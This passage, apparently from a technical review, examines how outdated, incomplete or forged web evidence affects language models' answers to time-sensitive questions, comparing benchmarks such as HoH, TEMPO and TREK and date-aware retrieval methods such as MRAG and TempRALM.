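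These four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones would surely score higher. Researchers still use the questions to test models on long prompts. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), for example, includes both the core and the full set among its eight benchmarks, with text extracted from web pages as context and a limit of 128,000 tokens.

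## HoH and TEMPO: outdated or incomplete evidence, and retrieval that uses dates

In LongSeal, researchers chose the misleading pages in the prompts. In ordinary use a retriever chooses the pages, and most retrievers rank them by topic, not date. The HoH benchmark measures how much one outdated passage harms a model's answers when the model also has the current one. TEMPO covers questions that need evidence from more than one period. Three other studies tried to improve retrieval by ranking passages by date as well as topic. Two of the methods retrieved clearly better passages, but the answers improved less than the retrieval did, and both methods missed many current passages when another team tested them on HoH.

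### Turning Wikipedia edits into questions

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the 96,124 questions in *HOH* ("How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation") by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024.

A program split the old and new versions of each page into sentences and found the ones that had changed. Simple rules removed changes of spelling, pronouns and common phrases. A small model trained on about 2,000 hand-labelled sentence pairs then judged whether each remaining edit changed a fact. It was right on 96.8% of the pairs held back for testing. These filters cut 3.7 million edited pairs to about 134,000. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote a question that the old and new sentences answer differently, and language models reviewed the result.

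For example, the page on the Master of the Horse, a post in the British royal household, named Lord de Mauley in the June copy and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. The question "Who is the current Master of the Horse?" therefore has a current answer, an outdated answer and a passage supporting each. If a fact changes again, the program adds the newer answer and marks the previous one as outdated.

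Some of the automatically written questions are odd, such as one that asks which opponent Jamaica's football team had just played when the player statistics on its page were last correct. But people checked 500 questions on four criteria, including clarity and accuracy, and found at least 98.4% acceptable on each.

### What one outdated passage cost

The main tests used 10,000 of these questions. Each prompt gave the current date and the date each passage was last modified, so the models had what they needed to choose between two versions. The prompt also told them to use the most up-to-date information and allowed them to answer "Unsure".

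The table compares two prompts, each containing the current passage and a second passage. The second passage is an ordinary distractor on a similar topic in one prompt and the outdated version in the other.

| Model | Right, with distractor (%) | Right, with outdated passage (%) | Change (points) | Wrong, with distractor (%) | Wrong, with outdated passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.2 | 83.0 | −10.2 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
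| GPT-4o (1,000 questions) | 93.6 | 78.1 | −15.5 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 68.1 | −22.2 | 4.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.8 | 55.6 | −24.2 | 3.5 | 21.7 |

Prompt length can't explain these losses, since both prompts hold two passages. Irrelevant passages did much less damage. Going from one to six lowered scores by 0.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.5 for GPT-4o, 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0 for Qwen. For every model, this was a smaller loss than one outdated passage caused. Sorting the passages by date did not reliably help. With the newest first, Llama 3.1 70B rose to 90.1% but Qwen fell to 42.1%.

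Ouyang and colleagues also gave the models both passages and asked them to judge whether the current answer and the outdated answer were up to date. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when it judged both answers properly, but only 24.7% when it misjudged both. Many of the errors therefore seem to come from failing to identify the newer passage, even with the dates printed beside the passages.

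The outdated passages in HoH are older versions of the same pages as the current ones, so they are nearly identical except for the changed fact. The researchers point out that old information on the web is more varied. Some of it would be easier to dismiss, but web pages often lack the reliable dates that HoH provides.

### From "Unsure" to a wrong answer

The researchers also tried prompts with an outdated passage, one distractor and no current passage. With these prompts, Llama 3.1 70B was right 11.9% of the time and wrong 83.1%. From memory alone, it was right 9.4% of the time and wrong 28.6%, and it answered "Unsure" to the rest. The outdated passage barely changed its accuracy but nearly tripled its wrong answers. Among the smaller models, wrong answers rose from 15.1% to 79.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.1% to 71.2% for Qwen.

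A benchmark that counted only correct answers would show this as a search gain of 2.5 points for the large model. In the search gain formula, *b* did not fall below *c*, because *c* was already close to zero.

A model given one passage from July, and told that today is 1 November, cannot tell that the fact has changed since, so most of these wrong answers aren't really reading errors. The most useful reply would give the name and say that it was correct in July. But the prompt asked for as few words as possible, so the only alternative to an outdated name was "Unsure".

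In the full test, a search engine returned 20 documents, giving some preference to recent ones, and a retriever picked the best five passages from them. Search still helped enormously:

| Model | Memory only (%) | With search (%) | Search gain (points) | Wrong with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.4 | 64.8 | +55.4 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 56.8 | +52.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 46.1 | +45.4 | 16.2 |

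Outdated passages reduced the very large gain from retrieval but did not come close to cancelling it. All the questions come from edits made after May 2024, and Llama 3.1's knowledge stops in December 2023, so the model had almost no correct answers that retrieval could turn into wrong ones, unlike DeepSeek-R1 on SealQA.

### TEMPO: questions that need more than one period

Evidence can also be accurate but incomplete. *TEMPO* contains 1,730 questions that people posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The questions cover 13 subjects, from Bitcoin to genealogy, and 801 of them are about history. They average about 300 words, far longer than any question in FreshQA or HoH.

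Seven graduate students gathered the passages needed to answer each question, using pages linked in the posted answers and pages that Google's Gemini suggested. They also collected passages that were on the right topic but did not cover the required period.

A typical question of this kind is how the rules or behaviour of something have changed since 2017. Ten good pages about 2017 would not answer it, because a comparison also needs evidence about the present. Recall@k can miss this if it counts a question as successful once any relevant passage turns up. *TEMPO* therefore adds a measure called temporal coverage:

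coverage@k = (periods covered by at least one of the first k passages) / (periods the question needs)

In the main experiments, each question that compares periods needs evidence from two of them, an earlier one and a later one. GPT-4o reads each retrieved passage and decides which of the two periods it covers. Ten passages about 2017 and none about the present would score 0.5, because they cover only one of the two periods.

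ReasonIR, the best of the 12 retrievers on this measure, averaged 72.4% in its first ten passages, while BM25, which matches words, averaged 32.8%. The researchers read the top figures as meaning that about 30% of these questions lacked complete evidence, but the share could be higher. If each question involves two periods, an average of 72.4% means that between 28% and 55% of questions lacked complete evidence. The share is 28% if those questions had evidence for neither period, and 55% if they all had evidence for one.

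The retrievers also made little use of the time words in the questions and matched mostly on topic. Removing phrases such as "since 2017" lowered their ranking scores by an average of 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, and BM25's score barely changed.

### Why retrieval lowered Llama 3's score

The researchers then gave the retrieved passages to Llama 3 70B and had GPT-4o score its answers from 0 to 100.

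| Passages in the prompt | Coverage of needed periods (%) | Answer score | Change from no passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.3 | – |
| From BM25 | 32.8 | 73.8 | −3.5 |
| From BGE, which compares meanings | 66.1 | 74.8 | −2.5 |
| From DiVeR, built for questions that need reasoning | 71.4 | 75.6 | −1.7 |
| All the needed passages | – | 80.5 | +3.2 |

These scores are averages over 13 subjects, so ten questions about the cryptocurrency IOTA count as much as 801 about history. Weighting each subject by its number of questions gives 75.1 with no passages, 72.2 with BM25, 73.6 with BGE, 73.9 with DiVeR and 78.5 with all the needed passages. The order stays the same, and the loss from BM25 shrinks to 2.8 points. BM25 scored below no retrieval in all 13 subjects, so this small loss is unlikely to be due to chance.

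The researchers suggest that incomplete evidence misled the model, and that evidence from the wrong period is worse than none. The results fit this, since BM25, the retriever with the lowest coverage, did the most harm. But BM25 was also much worse at finding passages on the right topic, so the same ranking would appear if irrelevant text caused the harm and dates played no part. A cleaner test would give the model passages from one period in one run and from both in another.

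Another possible explanation is the prompt, which instructed Llama 3 to answer based on the context documents. A similar instruction led GPT-3.5 to lose correct answers in *PAT-Questions*. If a model can answer three quarters of a question from memory, following such an instruction could make its answer much worse.

The scoring may also be too coarse to show the benefit of good evidence, as the researchers partly acknowledge. GPT-4o estimated what share of the posted answer's content appeared in the model's answer. This scale doesn't penalize wrong dates or invented details, and it gives no credit for correct material missing from the posted answer, even though an answer based on good passages might well include some. Even perfect retrieval raised the score by only 3.2 points, when it could have risen by 22.7.

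Llama 3 started from a high score, perhaps because nearly half of the questions concern events before 1900, which its training text covers well. That text may also have included some of the Stack Exchange answers. So the result shows that mediocre retrieval can hurt a model that already answers well without it, but it remains uncertain how large the harm is and how much of it comes from missing periods.

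### MRAG: separating the topic from the date

In *MRAG*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested how retrievers handle dates before trying to improve retrieval. They built TempRAGEval, which has 1,000 questions drawn from *SituatedQA* and a similar dataset, TimeQA. For most of them, people changed the date without changing the answer. For example, a question about who owned the Arnolfini Portrait between July and November 1842 might become one about its last owner after 1700. The answer is still the National Gallery, but the question no longer contains the year in the passage.

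On the *SituatedQA* half, this lowered the share of questions whose first retrieved passage was gold evidence from 45.0% to 20.3%, even with a strong language model re-ranking the results. The retrievers had been matching the digits of the dates, and they gave unusually high scores to passages with the same day and month as the question but a different year.

MRAG needs no training and ranks passages by topic and date separately. For the question "Who won the latest America's Next Top Model as of 2021?", the correct answer is Kyla Coleman, who won season 24 in 2018. The ordinary re-ranker put a passage about season 17 first.

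1. A language model splits the question into a topic (the winner of *America's Next Top Model*) and a date condition (the latest, as of 2021).
2. A retriever searches Wikipedia for the topic alone and returns 1,000 passages. Keywords reduce these to 100, and the re-ranker sorts them by how well they match the topic.
3. The program splits those passages into about 500 sentences. This stops a stray date elsewhere in a passage from counting.
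4. A language model also sums up each of the top five passages in one sentence. The season 24 page gives the date and the winner in different sentences, and the summary joins them: Coleman won the competition in 2018.
5. Keywords cut the list to 200 sentences, and each gets a topic score and a date score. The date score comes from a fixed curve, which for this question favours dates close to 2021 but not after it.
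6. The program multiplies the two scores and ranks each passage by its best sentence. The answering model reads whole passages, because they give more background.

Suppose the season 17 sentence from 2011 scores 0.80 for topic and 0.90 for date, and the season 24 sentence scores 0.78 and 0.97 (these numbers are invented). Multiplying each sentence's two scores gives 0.72 for season 17 and 0.76 for season 24, so the season 24 sentence ranks higher even though its wording matches the question slightly less well.

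The summaries can introduce errors. One passage said the Anaheim Ducks, an ice hockey team, had won a playoff series in 2009. Its summary said they won the Stanley Cup that year, but their only title was in 2007. The researchers therefore summarised only the top five passages and did not give the summaries to the answering model.

### What MRAG added to the answers

On the rewritten questions, the share with gold evidence among the first five retrieved passages rose from 66.6% to 74.3% for TimeQA and from 45.3% to 59.2% for SituatedQA. The table shows the effect on answers, counting only exact matches as correct.

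| Model and questions | Memory, reasoning in steps (%) | Ordinary retrieval (%) | MRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TimeQA | 16.8 | 44.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *SituatedQA* | 49.6 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TimeQA | 33.2 | 54.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *SituatedQA* | 69.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |

The TimeQA questions mostly concern obscure people, so models score low from memory and any retrieval helps. The *SituatedQA* questions are about well-known teams and championships. On these, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 2.0 points lower with ordinary retrieval than from memory. With MRAG, which ranks by date, it scored 0.2 points higher than from memory, a difference of one question out of 500.

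However, the same model scored 59.0% from memory without step-by-step reasoning, and ordinary retrieval would be a gain of 8.0 points over that baseline.

Better retrieval improved accuracy, but by less than it improved evidence recall. With the 8-billion-parameter model, evidence recall rose by 7.7 points and accuracy by 5.2 on TimeQA, while on SituatedQA they rose by 13.9 and 5.8 points. The 70-billion-parameter model received 20 passages per SituatedQA question. Evidence recall in those passages rose from 55.5% to 69.0%, but accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. With either retrieval method, the 20 passages contained the text of the correct answer for 94% of questions, so the large model could often find it without the better ranking.

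With MRAG, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked at five passages, while ordinary retrieval sometimes needed more to reach its peak. The 70-billion-parameter model still did best on *SituatedQA* with 20 passages. When given the subject's whole Wikipedia page, about 16 passages long, the smaller model scored 45.2% on TimeQA and the larger one 48.1%, both below their scores with MRAG. Ordinary retrieval also beat the whole page with the larger model, but not with the smaller one.

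The best scores came from having the model answer from each passage separately and then choose among the answers, much as Gopher did. With MRAG's passages, the 70-billion-parameter model reached 72.2% on *SituatedQA*, 3.2 points higher than when it answered from memory. Reading passages separately keeps an old fact from appearing in the same prompt as the right one, but it requires more model runs. MRAG takes about 2.3 seconds per question to rank the passages, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary re-ranker.

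Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all of these questions are about periods that the models' training covers. Retrieval would presumably matter more for dates after a model's cutoff, where memory would be weaker.

### TempRALM: preferring the most recent passage

A simpler method handles questions about the latest event. Gade and Jetcheva (2024), in *It's About Time*, added a date score to the retriever in Atlas, the 2022 model trained to rely on retrieved text. Their version, TempRALM, computes

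date score = α / (question date − passage date)

where α is an adjustable weight. It rescales the result to the same range as the topic score and adds the two. Passages dated after the question drop out entirely.

The researchers tested it on tennis, using a program to turn a table of Grand Slam matches from 1978 to 2019 into about 50,000 short, dated passages. The 128 test questions are about the most recent tournament, such as who won the US Open women's final. The researchers asked every question twice, once with a 2019 date and once with a 2020 date, such as 31 December 2019 and 1 January 2020. The right answer is the same both times because no new tournament took place between the two dates.

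| After training on 64 examples | Atlas | TempRALM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, questions dated 2019 (%) | 74.68 | 75.78 |
| Correct answers, questions dated 2020 (%) | 40.93 | 68.44 |
| Right passage ranked first, 2020 (%) | 24 | 64 |
| Right passage in the first five, 2020 (%) | 63 | 75 |

Atlas lost 34 points when only the year in the question changed, presumably because it had been matching "2019" in the question with "2019" in the passage. TempRALM recovered most of that loss. It ranked the right passage first 40 points more often, and correct answers rose by 27.5 points.

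Atlas had the right passage in its top five 63% of the time in both years, yet its accuracy fell sharply. This suggests that either the order of the passages mattered a lot to this small model or the part of Atlas that writes the answer was also matching years. Gade and Jetcheva don't report a score without retrieval, so the gain from search is unknown. They also don't report whether TempRALM could manage with fewer passages.

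The tennis data suit the method unusually well because every passage describes one match on one date, and the newest relevant passage is always the right one. Gade and Jetcheva first tried Wikipedia pages and got poor results because the extra text made it hard to connect events with their dates.

### An adaptive date window

For a question about 2016, retrieval should not simply favour the newest passage. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that first classifies each question as current, historical or timeless. For a historical question, it accepts passages within a window around the date asked about. The window is about four months either side of an exact day, one year either side of a year given alone, and five years for a decade. If no passages fall inside the window, the system widens it up to a limit.

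The researchers compared this adaptive system with a fixed window of two years either side. On 77 questions written from templates, the adaptive system scored 94.8% and the fixed window 93.5%, a difference of one question. On 193 questions about six people or subjects it hadn't seen, it scored 76.2% against 68.4%, a difference too large to be chance. On 500 questions from TimeQA, it selected a sentence containing the answer for 29.6%, against 27.0% for the fixed window, a difference that chance could explain. A ranker that, like TempRALM, favours passages close in date scored 23.4%, clearly worse than the adaptive system.

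Most of the improvement came from components other than the date window. When the researchers removed one component at a time, keeping only passages about the right person or subject and choosing a sentence with a suitable date had the largest effects. Checking whether the evidence was sufficient, and searching again if not, made the system slower and added no correct answers.

Every retrieving system in the comparison supplied five passages, so the study doesn't show that better dating allows shorter prompts. It also used a small program that copies its answer from the text, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large language model would gain. Retrieval scores that check dates can also overstate the benefit of a date filter. One of the study's measures is whether the top passage is dated within two years of the year in the question, which is almost exactly the rule the fixed window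 applies.

### When a date score loses the current page

HoH is a harder test because it holds several versions of each page, and the newest document overall may be irrelevant to the question. Ouyang and colleagues ran MRAG and TempRALM on it and checked how often the first five results included the current and the outdated text. They also tested their own search engine with and without its preference for recent pages. The first two rows of the table are based on whole documents and the rest on passages.

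| Ranking method | Current text in first five (%) | Outdated text in first five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, no date preference | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Search engine, preference for recent pages | 70.2 | 49.5 |
| Ordinary passage ranking | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| TempRALM | 47.3 | 24.0 |
| MRAG | 31.8 | 5.7 |

MRAG removed nearly all the outdated passages, but it lost more than half of the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how the answers changed, but their other results allow an estimate. For Llama 3.1 70B, an outdated passage beside the current one lowers accuracy by about 10 points. Losing the current passage lowers it by about 84 points, since the model then answers from memory, with 9.4% accuracy. To improve accuracy, a date score therefore has to remove at least eight outdated passages for every current one it loses. For Qwen, which outdated text misleads more easily, it has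 to remove about three.

None of the methods reached even the lower figure. The search engine's preference for recent pages removed 2.3 outdated documents for each current one lost, while TempRALM and MRAG each removed about 1.2 outdated passages for each current one. All three probably made answers less accurate on HoH. If a wrong answer counts as worse than "Unsure", so that each one cancels a right answer, Qwen's break-even ratio falls to about two, and the search engine's preference for recent pages might then help that model.

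The likely reason is that a fact can be current without being recent. Lord Ashton's appointment was on a page dated 1 July and was still true on 1 November. Before rescaling, TempRALM's date score for a passage four months old is a quarter of its score for one a month old, so a newer page on a similar topic can rank above the right one. MRAG has a different weakness, because a sentence such as "The current Master of the Horse is The Lord Ashton of Hyde" contains no date to score.

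A more promising rule would compare dates only among passages that answer the question equally well. The adaptive system does roughly this for questions about the present. It keeps the passages that match the question's words about equally well, then puts the latest first. On HoH, this rule would choose the newest version of the right page without penalising pages whose facts haven't changed for months.

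## TREK: where thirteen models with web search go wrong

On HoH, ranking rules that favoured recent pages often discarded older pages that were still correct. A model that runs its own searches has no such rule and must judge which page to believe. Hu and colleagues tested thirteen models on this in October 2026 with TREK, a set of 144 questions about fast-changing facts. Search improved every model's score, by 2 to 31 points. When the researchers traced the mistakes of the two best models, the models repeated most of them even with the right page in the prompt. Other 2026 studies attribute failures to search instead, and part of the disagreement comes from how each team counts a failure.

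### What search added for each model

The questions come from three benchmarks: 49 from FreshQA that are fast-changing and need several facts, 64 fast-changing ones from SealQA's full set, and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, whose questions need several rounds of searching. The models wrote their own queries and could open pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models used their developers' search tools, and the open-weight models used Tavily, a commercial search service. Google's tool doesn't reveal its results, so the Gemini models searched through an OpenAI model, which passed back a list of results.

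All of these scores are at high reasoning effort:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Memory only (%) | With search (%) | Search gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 | 11.8 | 16.0 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 16.7 | 40.3 | +23.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 | 13.2 | 26.4 | +13.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 15.3 | 17.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 | 16.0 | 29.2 | +13.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 13.9 | 34.7 | +20.8 |
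| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 18.8 | 31.2 | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not published | 25.0 | 51.4 | +26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not published | 26.4 | 49.3 | +22.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | not published | 29.2 | 50.7 | +21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not published | 34.0 | 64.6 | +30.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | not published | 35.4 | 58.3 | +22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | 48.6 | 70.1 | +21.5 |

Model size explains little of the variation in gains from search. Qwen3.8 27B gained almost twice as much as Qwen3 235B, an older model nearly nine times as large. Gemma 4 31B, about the same size as Qwen3.8, got only three more questions right with search than without it.

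Some models may gain little because they don't open the pages they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave several models the same ten search results for each question. Qwen3 8B answered without opening any page in 76.0% of its searches, Gemma 4 31B in more than half, and gpt-oss-120b in 2.6%. In TREK, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 have the two smallest gains, and gpt-oss-120b has one of the larger ones among the open models. A snippet may be enough for a single fact, but TREK's questions usually need more. Some models may also gain little because they use the search tools badly. In *LiveNewsBench*, where accuracy on fresh news questions ran from 11% to 90%, Zhang and colleagues found from their logs that some models had trouble following the instructions for calling a search tool.

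The models that knew most didn't lose out here, as they had with pasted results on SealQA. GPT-5.4 got 74 questions wrong from memory, and search cut that number by 31, or 42%. Search cut errors by 28% for Qwen3.8 27B and by 15% for Qwen3 235B. The strongest models had less room to improve, so their plain gains greatly understate how well they used search by this measure.

GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% from memory, which is high for a test of changing facts. Part of the reason is that its knowledge runs to the end of August 2025, while 91 of the 144 questions refer to 2025 and only 21 to 2026. The cutoff doesn't fully explain the score, because GPT-5.4 mini has the same cutoff and scored 35.4%.

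Higher reasoning effort also raised some models' scores. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 44.4% without the high-effort setting and 70.1% with it. Its score from memory rose by the same amount, so the gain from search stayed at 21.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini gained 13.9 points from search without high effort and 22.9 with it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with search at either setting. On SealQA's core questions, more effort had no consistent effect on the scores of OpenAI's older models.

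At high effort with search, GPT-5.4 processed about 41,000 tokens per question and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 213,000, compared with roughly 100 for a question alone. These totals probably count a page again each time the model reprocesses its prompt. Gemini still processed about five times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and answered eight fewer questions correctly.

### One model, several search tools

Hu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8 27B with four search tools each.

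| Search tool | GPT-5.4 (%) | Qwen3.8 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Anthropic's web search | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1 | 42.4 |

GPT-5.4 gained 21.5 points with its developer's search tool and lost between 5 and 13 points with each of the other tools. With Tavily, all of the loss came from InfoDeepSeek, where GPT-5.4 answered 17 of the 31 questions correctly from memory but only 6 with search. It seems to have replaced correct answers from memory with results from a weaker search.

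OpenAI's search results can't be that much better than Tavily's, because Qwen3.8 scored only three questions higher with them. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5.4 to work with its own search tool, and the tool may give GPT-5.4 more than the bare list of results that Qwen received. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

This also makes it harder to compare open and proprietary models, because the open models in the main table used Tavily. With Anthropic's search, Qwen3.8 27B would have gained 30.6 points, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

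An agent can score about the same with different outside search services while seeing different amounts of evidence. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran the same GPT-5.4 agent on 100 questions from SealQA's full set with three services, and it got 25 right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. At least one of the three runs was right on 44 questions, though some of that is the luck of having three tries. The agent saw text that supported the right answer, in a snippet or an opened page, for 33 questions with Brave, 24 with Tavily and 19 with Firecrawl, so with each service it saw no such text on at least two thirds of the questions. A language model made those judgments, and a person who checked a sample of its labels agreed with 94%.

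### How the researchers traced each failure

To find out what went wrong, Hu and colleagues took the wrong answers of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and put each through the same procedure:

1. People check whether the reference answer and the marking were right. If either was wrong, the case drops out.
2. A program checks whether the addresses of the gold pages were among the search results. If not, a language model looks for the same facts on the other pages that the search returned.
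3. If the evidence is missing, the language model reads the queries. Sensible queries mean the search engine failed, and poor queries mean the model did.
4. The model answers again from the gold pages alone. A wrong answer counts as a failure of interpretation.
5. If that answer is right, the model tries once more with the gold pages and everything its search had returned. A wrong answer now counts as distraction.

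Steps 4 and 5 run whether or not the search succeeded, so a failed search can also count as a reading failure. In the search gain formula, steps 2 and 3 test *r*, the chance that the evidence is in the prompt, and steps 4 and 5 test *a*, accuracy when the evidence is there.

GPT-5.4 had reading failures in 88.9% of its traced cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had them in all of its traced cases. Search failures occurred in 27.8% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 23.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Distraction was the more common type of reading failure, but interpretation failures became more common on harder questions. Two doctoral students checked the program's labels and agreed closely with them.

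The percentages rest on few cases. Together with the significance tests, they work back to these counts:

| Traced failures | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Search found the evidence, reading failed | 13 | 20 |
| Search missed the evidence, and reading failed when it was supplied | 3 | 6 |
| Search missed the evidence, reading was fine | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 26 |

The two models gave 43 and 51 wrong answers, so about half are missing from this table. Many of those presumably had bad reference answers. Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the annotation errors came from answers that had changed since they were written, and another 10% from gold pages that no longer supported the answer. They still scored the models against the original references, which penalizes a model for finding a newer answer and rewards it for recalling the old one. The search gains in the main table are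 therefore probably too low.

The procedure is also slightly biased towards classing errors as reading failures, because it only examines questions that a model has already got wrong, and these are likely to be hard to answer even with the right page. Still, in 33 of the 44 cases the search had found the evidence and the model failed again on a second try with that evidence. Better search alone would have fixed only two cases.

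### Near misses, forged dates and invented pages

The live web changes too quickly for an exact repeat, so the researchers then fixed the pages in each prompt and left search out. They objected that the distractors in LongSeal and HoH are nearly all older than the gold page, which lets a model succeed by picking the newest one. Their own set has four kinds. The examples concern who has won the most Album of the Year awards:

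| Distractor | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | A real page from before the answer changed | Before February 2024: Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied on four |
| Near miss | A real page, preferably a newer one, that answers a slightly different question | 2026: Taylor Swift has the most among artists |
| Republished | An outdated page with a new date | "2026": Coyne and Ghenea are tied |
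| Invented | The gold page with a few words changed | "2026": John Hanes holds the record with six |

Every prompt contained the gold evidence and up to 20 distractors. In the two hardest conditions, about half of the distractors were republished or invented. One of these conditions showed each page's web address, and the fakes had addresses like totally-real-news.info, while the other hid all addresses.

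| Accuracy (%) | Gold evidence alone | Outdated | Outdated and near misses | With fakes, addresses shown | With fakes, addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.8 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.1 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 43.1 | 34.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 64.2 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 34.8 | 28.6 |
| Average prompt (tokens) | – | 53,000 | 46,000 | 53,000 | 52,000 |

Outdated pages lowered each model's score by 6 or 7 points. Replacing half of them with near misses lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by another 9 points even though the prompts got shorter, so length can't explain that drop. Qwen3.8 answered only three fewer questions correctly after the same change, so the extra harm from near misses is less certain than the harm from fakes, which was large for all three models.

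In the hardest condition, GPT-5.4 mini scored 34.0% with the right page in its prompt, compared with 35.4% from memory. Misleading text had cancelled the benefit of the evidence, as longer prompts did for GPT-4o mini on LongSeal. Qwen3.8 still doubled its score from memory, because that score was so low.

The number of outdated pages hardly mattered. On the 64 SealQA questions, GPT-5.4 mini scored 62.5% with 5 outdated pages, 57.8% with 10, 60.9% with 15 and 57.8% with 20. Moving the gold page between the beginning, middle and end gave 59.4%, 57.8% and 60.9%. One question is worth 1.6 points, so none of these differences means much, and a test this small would miss a real effect of a few points. Still, GPT-5.4 mini showed nothing like GPT-4o mini's sharp drop in accuracy on pages largely drawn from the same pool. The researchers didn't vary the number of near misses or fakes, and adding more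 of those could well lower accuracy.

The fake pages are a severe test and may be an unfair one. The program that generated them could give several pages the same wrong answer, so a prompt could contain the gold page and five near-copies that all contradicted it in the same way. Because the pages' addresses were hidden, even a careful reader might have no good reason to choose the gold page. Two people checked 30 questions and could still identify the correct answer each time, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that other questions may have become impossible to answer.

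The prompt didn't help either. It told the models to look for the most recent value and order the documents by date. A republished page has a recent date even when its content is old, so a model that follows these instructions will sometimes choose it.

### Filtering helped against fakes and little else

Hu and colleagues tried to rescue the models in three ways. Filtering adds a step in which the model reads everything and names the documents worth keeping, then answers from those. Re-ranking scores each document for relevance and date and keeps the best ten. The date part of that score is

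date weight = 2^(−(age in days / 365)²)

so a page one year old keeps half its relevance score and a page two years old keeps a sixteenth. The third method extracts a candidate answer and its evidence from each document, then compares them.

| Accuracy (%) | Outdated and near misses | With fakes, addresses shown | With fakes, addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, all documents | 55.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 |
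| GPT-5.4 mini, re-ranked | 54.9 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, filtered | 52.8 | 57.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, all documents | 61.8 | 43.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, re-ranked | 56.3 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, filtered | 58.3 | 59.0 | 43.1 |

Filtering recovered about 15 points when the addresses were visible and 8 or 9 when they weren't. Without fakes, it made both models slightly worse, so the second step wasn't worth adding for ordinary search results. Re-ranking mostly lowered scores, which fits the results on HoH, and any rule that rewards recent dates fails when dates are forged. Comparing candidate answers didn't reliably help either.

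The paper gives GLM-4.7-Flash two different scores for filtering with addresses shown, 19.8% in one table and 41.4% in another. Its scores on the three separate sets of questions are closer to the lower figure, which would mean that filtering badly hurt this model, the weakest of the three.

The researchers conclude that reasoning models can judge evidence well but don't do so unless asked. The wording of the prompts may be a simpler explanation. The filtering prompt told the model to remove untrustworthy information, while the ordinary prompt never mentioned trust. Adding that instruction to the ordinary prompt might have closed much of the gap.

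Hu and colleagues also swapped the labels on the pages without changing the text. Swapping the dates of gold and outdated pages lowered scores by 7.3 points, and swapping the addresses of gold and fake pages lowered them by 23.6. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely more on labels than on content. That seems right for addresses. The evidence for dates is weaker, because a model that relied on dates alone would have got nearly everything wrong after the swap. Most of the right answers stayed right, perhaps because a page's text often shows how old it is.

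### Whether search or reading is the weaker step

In the news test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by contrast, most errors came from retrieval. Over two weeks in February 2026, six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions written from each day's BBC reports in six languages. Of their 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from searches that returned too little useful information, and 32.7% came from "source divergence", where a chatbot found a page on the right subject with different details and answered from that. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right source. Turning search off for the questions from the US and Canada service lowered scores by 31 to 46 points.

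In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10 to 12%, and the chatbots answered from the English sources. This is a search failure if the search didn't return the Hindi article. If it did and the model used another page instead, Hu and colleagues would call the error distraction. Three language models labelled the errors, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them. For the two Gemini chatbots, they probably couldn't check whether the right page had been returned, since Google's tool doesn't show its results. Some of the 32.7% attributed to search may therefore be reading errors.

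A detail from a story a few hours old may be on only one or two pages, so the main difficulty is finding one of them. TREK's questions instead combine several facts, and the web has many older versions of each.

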